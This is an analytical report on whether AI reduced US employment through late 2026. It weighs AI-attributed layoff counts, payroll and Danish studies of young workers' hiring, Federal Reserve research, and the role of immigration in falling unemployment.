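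The comparison fits so far, but people can use a chatbot without installing cables or buying expensive machines, and companies can build AI directly into their processes. In Anthropic data the same researchers cite, 77% of the tasks businesses sent to Claude through its programming interface were for automation, compared with about half or less in the chatbot. They think redesigned workflows may threaten more jobs than chatbots do. However, in a PwC survey cited by Rogelberg, 56% of companies said they were getting nothing out of AI yet.

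### How the claims about AI's limits have held up

Acemoglu said in June 2026 that many workers used AI for small tasks like checking text and references. He didn't expect much more than that soon, except in a few fields such as biology and chemistry. By November his expectation looked too low for at least one kind of office work. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, gave a short prompt to a system he had built and received a 65-page economics paper about six hours later. He also estimated that about ten people with AI could handle much of the analytical work of the council, which had roughly 35 staff in his time.

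Furman judged the paper below the standard of a mid-level journal. It took someone with his training to read it and make that judgment, which supports Thompson's point that people need to check AI's work. It also helped that Furman could build the system himself. Most employers can't, and his experiment doesn't show that they can yet buy the reliable, ready-made products Acemoglu thinks they are waiting for.

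Other parts of the job are harder to hand over to AI. Furman thinks meetings, testimony and persuasion are less exposed than analysis and writing, and Jared Bernstein, another former chairman, thinks reading the room matters most. Casey Mulligan, formerly the council's chief economist, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped increase demand for economists. So a team that needs fewer people for its old work may not shrink.

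Claims about how slowly organisations change have so far held up better than claims about what AI can't do. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, so a limit observed in June is weak evidence about the following year. An argument for small job losses is safer if it relies on contracts, regulation and habit. The economist Steve Hanke argues that replacing workers on a massive scale would take too much electricity, water and computing power, but this obstacle is less secure because the computing power needed for a given task can fall quickly.

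### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are roughly 0.3% of all US layoffs, though people who think AI is already destroying many jobs often point to company announcements of them. Dong and Briggs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, American employers laid off some 1.6 million people, about 1% of their workers, in September 2026.

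Challenger's monthly figures vary widely. In the table, the May and October figures come from Lichtenberg, the March figure from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026), and the November figure from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
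| January | 7,624 | 7% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The count fell 97% from a record in May to the year's low in October, although AI had not become less able to replace people and business adoption kept rising. The count depends on which large companies happen to announce cuts in a given month and how they explain them. The October low and the November rise are therefore poor evidence that the threat had changed.

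Much of November's jump may come from Procter & Gamble, which said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 16,807 cuts at makers of consumer products, the most for that industry since at least 2012, and 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based. If most of these are the same jobs, the November figure includes losses that the company plans to spread over four years. Some of those losses may come from ordinary factory automation that has little to do with recent AI.

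Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI for job cuts and connecting it to long-term plans. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and one of them, Allstate, is reducing staff as part of an AI efficiency programme. If other industries follow, it will be harder to dismiss the announcements as a fashion among technology companies.

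#### What the counts miss

A company can shrink without announcing layoffs. If a department starts with 1,000 workers and 2% of those remaining leave each month without being replaced, about 785 are left after a year. The department has lost more than a fifth of its jobs, but Challenger and Goldman have no layoffs to count. Layoff counts also miss new positions that managers decide not to advertise.

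Goldman's August research gives some evidence that this is happening. According to Benzinga, job openings had generally grown more slowly since 2022 in industries more exposed to AI. A company with fewer openings can lose jobs through ordinary departures. This evidence is a good reason not to treat 208,000 as an upper limit, though it doesn't establish how many openings disappeared because of AI.

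#### What they may overstate

Companies also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Gimbel says a chief executive facing investors will talk about a changing world and the investments needed to succeed in it, rather than announce "I'm a really bad CEO". In January 2026, Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real reason might be past over-hiring. Employers attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions.

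This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show how many cuts companies mislabelled. Challenger's totals for 2026 are consistent with mislabelling but don't prove it. From January to November, cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% to 142,393, while announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41%. If companies had started giving AI as the reason for ordinary cuts, the AI total would rise and the total for other reasons would fall. But cuts for other reasons fell by about 566,000, and around half of that fall came from government, where the large cuts of 2025 had nothing to do with relabelling. If companies had relabelled some tens of thousands of cuts, these totals wouldn't reveal it.

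A better check is to look at what each company says. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported advice from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast that an employer's plan must name the work AI changes. Outsiders can test an insurer's claim that software now handles a particular kind of insurance claim, but they can't test a company's statement that only mentions "efficiency in the age of AI".

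Some companies may dismiss people to pay for AI, even though it can't yet do their work. This third kind of cut is harder to classify. Andy Challenger said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". This is most plausible in the technology industry, because it spends heavily on AI and announced 178,450 job cuts through November, more than any other industry. By Goldman's figures, companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings this year. These totals are consistent with Challenger's account, but they don't show which jobs companies cut to free up money.

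When a company cuts support staff to buy computer chips, AI has in a sense caused the job losses, and the result for those workers is the same as if AI had replaced them. But this isn't substitution, because nobody has shown that a machine can do their work. The company's customers still need support, and it may have to hire again if AI doesn't provide it.

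## Whether AI caused the weak hiring in exposed jobs

Records of individual workers and firms are more detailed than layoff announcements or studies of the whole economy. They show that hiring into exposed jobs has been weak since late 2022, especially for people in their early twenties. It is harder to tell whether AI is the cause, because several other things changed for the same employers at about the same time.

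### The other possible causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, when demand for digital services surged, as an economist explained in the St. Louis Fed's *Six Questions for an Economist on Employment and Generative AI*. A 2022 tax change also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. In 2025, new tariffs made many employers unsure of their costs.

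Each of these causes predicts something that researchers can check:

| Possible cause | Why it could reduce hiring in exposed jobs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Companies borrow and expand less | Hiring stays weak after rates fall |
| Over-hiring in technology | Companies already have enough staff | The same pattern outside technology |
| Tariffs | Uncertain employers postpone hiring | The gap opened before 2025 |
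| Remote work | Beginners are harder to train at a distance | The same pattern in jobs that people can't do from home |
| Disrupted schooling in the pandemic | New graduates have weaker skills | The same pattern in jobs that don't need a degree |

Some of the weakness is also much older than generative AI. Cline and Kaymak's *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (2025) reports that young college graduates' job-finding rate has been falling since about 2000. Hiring has also weakened in some jobs where AI does very little of the work. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) cites seasonal jobs for teenagers, where hiring had slowed by the summer of 2025.

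### How researchers separate the causes

Most of the studies compare changes, a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in employment in exposed jobs and subtract the change in other jobs, which removes anything that affected both equally, such as a general slowdown. Some subtract a second comparison as well:

effect = (young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

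If high interest rates hurt software companies, they should hurt 45-year-old programmers as well as 23-year-old ones, so the second subtraction would remove that effect. It would not remove the effect of something that hit only beginners in exposed jobs, such as companies training fewer graduates because of remote work.

Researchers can also compare jobs within the same firm in the same month. A tariff or an expensive loan affects the whole firm, so its effect largely cancels out of the comparison. Or they can compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't. This tests AI's effect most directly, but firms that adopt early may already have been growing faster or slower than the rest.

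### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

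Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start there were 89 at the end, where keeping pace would have meant 110:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19%

The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs still grew by about 4% across all ages.

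The gap in the Stanford study opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they displaced existing workers. Separations, which include both resignations and dismissals, fell among young workers in exposed jobs at least as much as among those in the least exposed jobs.

#### Testing the rival causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether other features of the exposed occupations could explain the gap. The table compares young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed, at firms with records going back to 2018.

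| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the weak hiring in exposed jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The measure of rate sensitivity is imperfect, since it comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries. But the gap between more and less exposed jobs kept growing after rates peaked and started to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

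Over-hiring in technology is also a weak explanation. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly. That also makes the 2022 tax change an unlikely cause. Young people's employment in exposed jobs did rise during the pandemic, by 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020. The whole gain had disappeared by November 2022, and the exposed jobs then lost another 17 points, whereas a correction for over-hiring should have stopped near the old level.

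Education is the main difficulty. Adjusting for it halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and with all three adjustments the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of 3. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so it is hard to find comparable jobs that differ only in exposure. If something other than AI hurt graduates' hiring, such as poor schooling in the pandemic, the adjustment is right and the smaller figure is better. But language models are good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, and if that is why fewer were hired, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The Stanford economists treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems fair. They also found a gap among occupations with few graduates, such as clerks and bank tellers, where it extended to workers aged up to 30.

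A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this even without AI. Such a slowdown has little effect on people who already have jobs, but it does affect people leaving university. Exposed jobs more often need a degree, so more of their workers enter the labour market at 22 or later, and a slowdown would hit the exposed group harder at those ages. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree.

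The strongest reason to suspect AI is that growth in young workers' employment varies with how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to measure, for each occupation, how much people hand tasks over to AI and how much they work with it. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the first measure had about 10% lower growth in young workers' employment. The second measure had no clear effect on young workers and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

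The decline was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most. This is weaker evidence, because the largest regional fall was in the West, where many of the technology companies that over-hired have their headquarters.

#### Weak points in the data

ADP's sample covers only its customers, and it has a higher share of large firms and exposed occupations than American employers as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in ADP's data but only 2.2 points in the survey.

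The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people did much better than other jobs according to the survey but slightly worse according to ADP. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which explains some of the difference. So there is good evidence that young people's office jobs declined, but the 19% figure probably shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

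The comparison within firms, which best accounts for tariffs and other shocks to particular companies, has also become less convincing. It was the main result in earlier versions of the study, which reported a relative decline of 13% and later 16%. The estimates in the latest version still indicate a relative decline, but they are imprecise in some samples and changed when the economists improved their data processing.

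On whether AI caused the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that "we cannot yet answer that question definitively" in the summary they published with the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

### The Danish study

ADP removes the names of its client firms, so the Stanford team couldn't check which of them used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and jobs.

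They then compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with workplaces that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Total hours changed similarly in both groups, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2%. Hiring, departures and the share of early-career workers also changed similarly, even where the employer had bought its own chatbot and trained staff to use it.

Denmark had the same puzzle as the United States, since early-career employment had fallen in several of the exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard could therefore ask how much of the fall AI adopters might account for. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the data allow a drop of at most a third of a percentage point in their early-career share:

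0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

The actual fall was about 0.6 points. Adopters' use of chatbots could explain less than a quarter of it, and the best estimate is none of it.

That is good evidence against large effects by the end of 2024, but it doesn't rule out effects as small as Goldman's estimates. The 11 occupations make up about a fifth of hours worked in Denmark. A fifth of American employment is 32 million jobs. If 43% of those were at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, losing 2% of the jobs at those workplaces would mean about 275,000 fewer jobs in two years, or roughly 11,000 a month, which is what Goldman's tracker estimated for the United States in May 2026. The comparison is rough, but because the study can't rule out a 2% loss, it can't show whether AI raised unemployment by a tenth of a point.

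The design would also miss one way that AI could reduce hiring. Managers may stop recruiting juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not their firms have adopted it. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would then show no difference, even though the expectation of AI had caused the fall in hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible explanation, along with the wider economy.

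### Why the two studies disagree

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Country and last month of data | United States, June 2026 | Denmark, December 2024 |
| Measure of AI | What AI could do in each occupation | Whether the employer encourages its use |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Adopting and other workplaces in the same occupations |
| Main age group | 22 to 25 | All ages, with early-career workers also studied separately |
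| Result | Young people's jobs in exposed occupations 19% short | No detectable difference |

Both studies found that young people were losing ground in exposed occupations, so they disagree less than the last row suggests. They differ over whether firms that use AI were responsible, and only the Danish study tested that directly.

Some of the difference arises because the American data are more recent. Chatbots mostly answered questions in 2024, while by mid-2026 companies could give whole tasks to AI agents. But the gap in ADP's data was already about two thirds of its present size in 2024, so timing can't be the main reason.

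The choice of exposure score doesn't seem to matter much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other scores, and with each one, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. Measuring AI adoption instead of exposure matters far more. An occupation can be highly exposed while few of its employers use AI, and its hiring can fall for reasons that affect employers whether or not they use AI.

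Denmark isn't an obvious outlier, because its employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones and its workers use AI about as much. France shows a similar split. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment at firms that use AI intensively was not significantly different from employment elsewhere. Contract terminations also fell, which again suggests fewer openings rather than widespread dismissals.

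The hardest result to reconcile with the Danish one comes from the United States. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found in 2025 that firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of juniors, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They counted a firm as an adopter if its job advertisements asked for skills in generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures ordinary use of chatbots, which needs no specialist. A firm that recruits AI specialists may be changing its workforce in other ways, but it may also be using AI far more seriously than a workplace where the boss only encourages people to try a chatbot. Which study has the better measure depends on whether casual or serious use removes jobs, which is still unsettled.

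### Layoffs or longer searches

Several regional Federal Reserve banks have studied how long people take to find work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs at a faster pace.

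A slower search can raise unemployment without a single extra layoff. If a share s of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at about

s ÷ (s + f)

With a job-separation rate of 1% and a job-finding rate of 25%, the unemployment rate settles at 3.8%. If the job-finding rate falls to 22%, unemployment rises to 4.3%, even though employers are dismissing no more people than before.

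Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic found no significant difference of this kind. But their test could have missed a small difference, and they used their own measure of exposure, so both results may be right.

Job finding has also slowed for workers less exposed to AI. Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso found in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026) that the chance of finding a job had fallen most for people with stable work histories and for people in highly exposed occupations. In a second article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they found that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the national decline since mid-2023. Whatever slowed hiring for these workers probably also slowed it for exposed workers, so AI likely accounts for well under half of the decline. They call exposure an important factor but not the dominant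 one.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) ranks the causes in much the same order. The overall drop in job openings explained the largest part of young people's worsening position between April 2023 and December 2025. Demand for AI-related jobs explained a smaller but meaningful part, particularly for new graduates. But the two causes overlap, since any vacancies that companies cancel because of AI are counted in the overall drop in openings.

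Among economists, Tucker Smith of the Dallas Fed blames AI most directly. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (2026), Smith studied Texas, where two thirds of surveyed firms used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years before. Three weeks later, in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026), Smith concluded that generative AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

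Pay has not fallen along with employment. The Dallas Fed reported that wages in exposed sectors were not falling, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by exposure. This does not rule out weaker demand for workers, which might be expected to reduce both pay and employment, because employers rarely cut pay, even in bad years, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares. Average pay could also hold up if AI makes experienced staff more valuable while replacing beginners.

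#### The graduates of 2026

Any harm AI was doing to graduates' job prospects should have been easier to see in the summer of 2026, when more AI was in use than ever and a new class was looking for jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey to compare that June, July and August with the same months of earlier years. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. They also found no significant increase when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking, which made the rate nearly two percentage points higher.

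This is a real problem for the view that AI is shutting graduates out of work altogether, but it doesn't contradict the Stanford study. A graduate who hoped to work in marketing but takes a job in a hospital isn't employed in an exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely, so remote work remains a rival explanation.

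The household survey reaches too few young people in each occupation for a precise answer. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* used the survey's data up to September 2026 and applied the double subtraction, comparing young with older workers. The estimate for exposed young workers was negative, in line with the payroll data. To test whether a result could come from chance, the researchers also reassigned exposure scores within broad sectors, and found that these false scores could produce something similar to one of their estimates.

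### How Goldman's evidence changed

Goldman's own view changed during the same period. *How much is AI really replacing jobs?* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a July 2025 report in which Goldman's economists saw "no sign of a significant impact on most labor market outcomes". Job growth, wages, unemployment and layoffs in exposed industries looked much like those elsewhere, though call centres were an exception. A few weeks later, *Goldman Sachs economist warns Gen Z tech workers* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported another exception, that unemployment among young technology workers was rising faster than in the sector as a whole.

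In Goldman's August 2026 study of several rich countries, job openings in exposed industries grew more slowly from the second half of 2022, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to PYMNTS. That timing weakens the case for AI as the cause, because ChatGPT was released only at the end of that half-year, when interest rates were already rising in all three countries.

The foreign data are more useful for ruling out purely American causes. Call-centre employment was also 33% below trend in Canada and 27% below in Germany. An American tax change can't explain that, though moving the work abroad could. In the broader information and communication sector, employment outside the United States was still close to its trend or above it, according to *Goldman Sachs*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Bursa. If AI were the only cause, employment there would probably be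 weaker, unless American companies are further ahead in using AI.

The same study found a larger effect on early-career workers. In the United States, 10% more exposure was associated with annual employment growth that was more than 0.2 percentage points slower for early-career workers, compared with 0.1 points slower for all workers. In Australia, the early-career figure was more than 0.6 points.

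Goldman's US estimate is much smaller than Stanford's. At 0.2 percentage points a year for every 10 points of exposure, jobs 50 points apart in exposure would diverge by one point a year, or less than 4% between November 2022 and June 2026. Stanford's comparison of the most and least exposed jobs gave 18%. Goldman's estimate is closer to the American Community Survey, which had a gap of about two points after two years. The exposure scores and age groups differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it is another reason to doubt that ADP's gap describes the whole country.

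By late October, a Goldman memo said the effects had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins. In its December tracker, the bank found a statistically significant link between AI adoption and weaker payrolls, although its broader test in March had found nothing significant.

The effect may have grown, which would fit the widening gap in the payroll data. It may instead have been there all along and become easier to distinguish from noise with another year of figures. The tests also differed. The 2025 report compared exposed industries with others on a range of outcomes, while the December one compared subsectors by how many businesses use AI and left out manufacturing.

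Statistical significance means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern, but over-hiring could have produced this one. As Lichtenberg reported, adoption was above 60% in computing and publishing, and software companies were among those that had hired too many people. A simple comparison of subsectors would therefore show weaker payrolls where adoption is high even if AI had no effect. The spread to finance and administrative services is more informative than the significance test because the boom in technology hiring explains less of the weakness there.

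### From a correlation to a national total

All these comparisons share a limit of Peng's estimate: they measure how exposed jobs did relative to others, so even a correlation that AI entirely caused wouldn't give a national total. In its simplest form, the relationship is

employment growth = a + b × exposure

Economists can estimate the slope, b, from the data. But AI can also change a, the growth that all occupations share, by making people spend more or less. Interest rates and population growth change a as well, so economists can't tell from the same data how much of a is due to AI. They call this problem the missing intercept.

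Goldman's figures show how much it matters. If average exposure is 25%, the share of work hours that Briggs's team thinks AI could automate, a loss of 0.1 points for every 10% means 0.25% of 160 million jobs a year. The total then depends on what AI does to the shared part:

| AI's effect on growth in every occupation | Total effect on jobs per year |
|---|---|
| −0.10 points | −560,000 |
| None | −400,000 |
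| +0.15 points | −160,000 |
| +0.25 points | 0 |

Every row is consistent with the same correlation. Comparisons between firms are also ambiguous. If firms that adopt AI grow by hiring people away from competitors, they do better than those competitors, but the country gains no jobs.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the missing part is small in Denmark because adopters affect other firms mainly by changing their own hiring or pay, and neither had changed. The exposed occupations' share of the country's hours and earnings also held steady at 20%, and 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI hadn't affected their pay. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on their finding no effect. Goldman did find one, so it can't use the same argument to conclude that the missing part is small.

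Exposed occupations employed 57% of the workers aged 22 to 25 in the Stanford payroll sample, so their 11% decline alone would have cut the age group's employment by about 6%. Employment fell by only 1.9% because other occupations took on more young people. Some of them may have wanted office jobs and settled for something else, but the totals don't measure that.

Atkinson and Yamco, of the Dallas Fed, avoided the problem by calculating a worst case. If every job lost among young people in the most exposed occupations had left somebody unemployed, that would have raised the national unemployment rate by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. They warn that the losses may reflect something other than AI that is correlated with exposure, such as education. Their figure leaves out older workers, but Stanford's data show no comparable gap for that group.

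## Why unemployment fell in 2026 instead of rising

US unemployment stayed below Goldman's 4.5% throughout the first eleven months of 2026, peaking at 4.4% in February and falling to 4.0% by November. The table gives the official figures, including revisions up to 4 December, as collected in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). The last column is the labour force as a share of everyone aged 16 or over.

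| Month in 2026 | Unemployment rate | Change in payroll employment | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.3% | +160,000 | 62.1% |
| February | 4.4% | −156,000 | 62.0% |
| March | 4.3% | +214,000 | 61.9% |
| April | 4.3% | +148,000 | 61.8% |
| May | 4.3% | +63,000 | 61.8% |
| June | 4.2% | +31,000 | 61.5% |
| July | 4.1% | −10,000 | 61.4% |
| August | 4.1% | +186,000 | 61.6% |
| September | 4.2% | +3,000 | 61.8% |
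| October | 4.1% | +144,000 | 61.9% |
| November | 4.0% | −6,000 | 61.8% |

In February, the month of the note, unemployment rose, as Mei had forecast, and employers cut 156,000 jobs. But the rate went back to 4.3% in March and fell gradually from June. In November it was 4.0%, compared with 4.5% in Mei's baseline and the 4.8% that Mei thought possible if companies adopted AI faster. That is about 800,000 fewer unemployed people than in the baseline and 1.3 million fewer than in the faster-adoption case.

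Sampling error, about 0.2 points for a single month's rate, can't explain a gap that large. It is less certain that unemployment fell than that it didn't rise, because the fall since January is only about 0.3 points, roughly the smallest change over several months that the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats as statistically significant. December's rate, due on 8 January 2027, would have to be half a point higher than November's to reach 4.5%.

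### Whether the labour force shrank

Many commentators attributed November's fall to people giving up looking for work. The labour force shrank by 178,000 while employment rose by 22,000, so the number of unemployed people fell by 200,000. If those 178,000 people had kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would have been 4.13%, almost the same as in October. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that the rate fell "for what economists call the wrong reason" and that the labour force had shrunk by 1 million over the year.

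That last figure is misleading because the government changed how it calculates the labour force during the year. The published total fell by about 1.07 million, from 171.57 million in November 2025 to 170.5 million a year later. Statisticians weight the household survey's answers to match the Census Bureau's population estimates. In January 2026 they switched to new estimates with about 1.5 million fewer men, mostly aged 25 to 54, and 1.3 million more women, many of them over 65. Men aged 25 to 54 are much more likely to work than women over 65, so the switch alone lowered the measured labour force by 1.4 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026).

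The bureau did not revise the official figures for 2025, so the two years aren't comparable. Adding back the 1.4 million turns the labour force's fall of 1.07 million into a rise of about 350,000. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, found a similar rise of 337,000 using an experimental series that the bureau publishes for such comparisons. The labour force had grown by more than 1 million the year before, so its growth slowed sharply but probably didn't stop.

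Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* assumes the population's make-up changed evenly from April 2020 onwards, which is unlikely to be exactly right. The population estimates for 2026 are also projections, and Berger notes that the next update could show the labour force shrank after all. The unemployment rate is much less uncertain, because the January switch left it unchanged.

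#### How much slower growth could have lowered the rate

In November 6.87 million people were unemployed, which is 4.03% of 170.5 million. If the labour force had grown by another 1 million over the past year instead of 337,000, it would have had about 660,000 more people. If every one of them had been unemployed, the rate would have been

(6.87 + 0.66) ÷ (170.5 + 0.66) = 4.4%

The uncorrected figure of a missing million would give an unemployment rate of 4.6%, just above Goldman's forecast. With the corrected figure, the rate stays just below 4.5% even under this extreme assumption.

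It is an upper bound because most people who join the labour force find work:

| Share of the 660,000 without a job | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| 4%, like everyone else | 4.0% |
| 20% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 100% | 4.4% |

Immigrants tend to have jobs. In October, unemployment was 3.2% among people born abroad and 4.1% among those born in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). New arrivals also rent homes and buy food, which creates some work for others. A realistic estimate is therefore probably near the top of the table, unless employers would have hired the same number of people no matter how many were available.

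#### Immigration, ageing and giving up

Lower immigration is the best-documented reason for the slowdown. Gross arrivals fell from around 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025, according to *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (Gooding, 2026). Departures probably exceeded arrivals in 2025 by between 70,000 and 260,000 people. The American Enterprise Institute's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), a joint project with Brookings, projects a net loss of 340,000 to 890,000 people in 2026, and a loss at the midpoint of that range would mean a decline in the total US population.

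The participation rate also fell by 0.3 points between January and November, or roughly 800,000 people. These months all use the new population estimates, so the switch to them didn't cause the fall. Some of the fall comes from more people reaching retirement.

There is less evidence that people gave up because they couldn't find work. About 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job in October, the same as in June. Only 448,000 of them had stopped looking because they thought no jobs were available to them, and that number had hardly changed in a month. Among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are retired, the share with a job held steady in November at 80.7%, according to Berger. The estimate that 178,000 people left the labour force that month may also be mostly noise. The bureau considers a monthly change in the household survey's employment estimate statistically significant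 only if it is about 650,000 or more.

### How many jobs the economy needed

Slower growth in the labour force reduces breakeven job growth, the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate unchanged. A simple version is

breakeven = monthly growth of the labour force × (1 − unemployment rate)

When the labour force was growing by 1 million a year, or 83,000 a month, breakeven (the monthly job growth that keeps unemployment steady) was about 80,000. With the labour force growing by 337,000 a year, it is about 27,000. Employers added an average of 62,000 jobs a month from February to November, 35,000 more than the new breakeven. Over ten months, that difference would lower unemployment by about 0.2 points, which is most of the actual fall. With the old breakeven, the same hiring would have raised the rate by 0.1 points, to 4.4%.

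This arithmetic is rough because it mixes the two government surveys and assumes that employers would have created the same number of jobs with more workers available, which exaggerates the effect of lower immigration. But it explains how unemployment could fall in a month with 6,000 fewer jobs. When breakeven job growth is close to zero, ordinary monthly variation will sometimes lower both jobs and unemployment.

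Goldman's economists understood this in February. Wallstreetcn reported on their analysis on 19 February, five days before Mei's note came out. They estimated that net immigration had fallen from about 1 million a year in the 2010s to 500,000 in 2025, and expected 200,000 in 2026. They put breakeven at 70,000 jobs a month, falling to 50,000 by the end of the year. Other forecasters have mostly given lower figures, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, collected:

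| Forecaster | Jobs needed per month | Earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, February 2026 | 50,000 by the end of 2026 | 70,000 at the start of the year |
| Dallas Fed, March 2026 | −3,000 on average in August to December 2025 | 250,000 in 2023 |
| Oxford Economics, August 2026 | 50,000, reaching zero in 2027 | Over 200,000 in 2022 and 2023 |
| Bank of America, December 2026 | 20,000 | 75,000 in 2024 |

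Much of the disagreement comes from immigration. Goldman expected net immigration to add 200,000 people in 2026, but Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute now project a net loss, a difference of 540,000 to 1.09 million people. About two thirds of foreign-born adults are in the labour force. If the same share applies to the people in that gap, Goldman's breakeven estimate was too high by 30,000 to 60,000 jobs a month. Correcting it would put breakeven between −10,000 and 20,000 jobs a month, which fits the Dallas Fed and Bank of America figures.

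#### What Goldman got wrong

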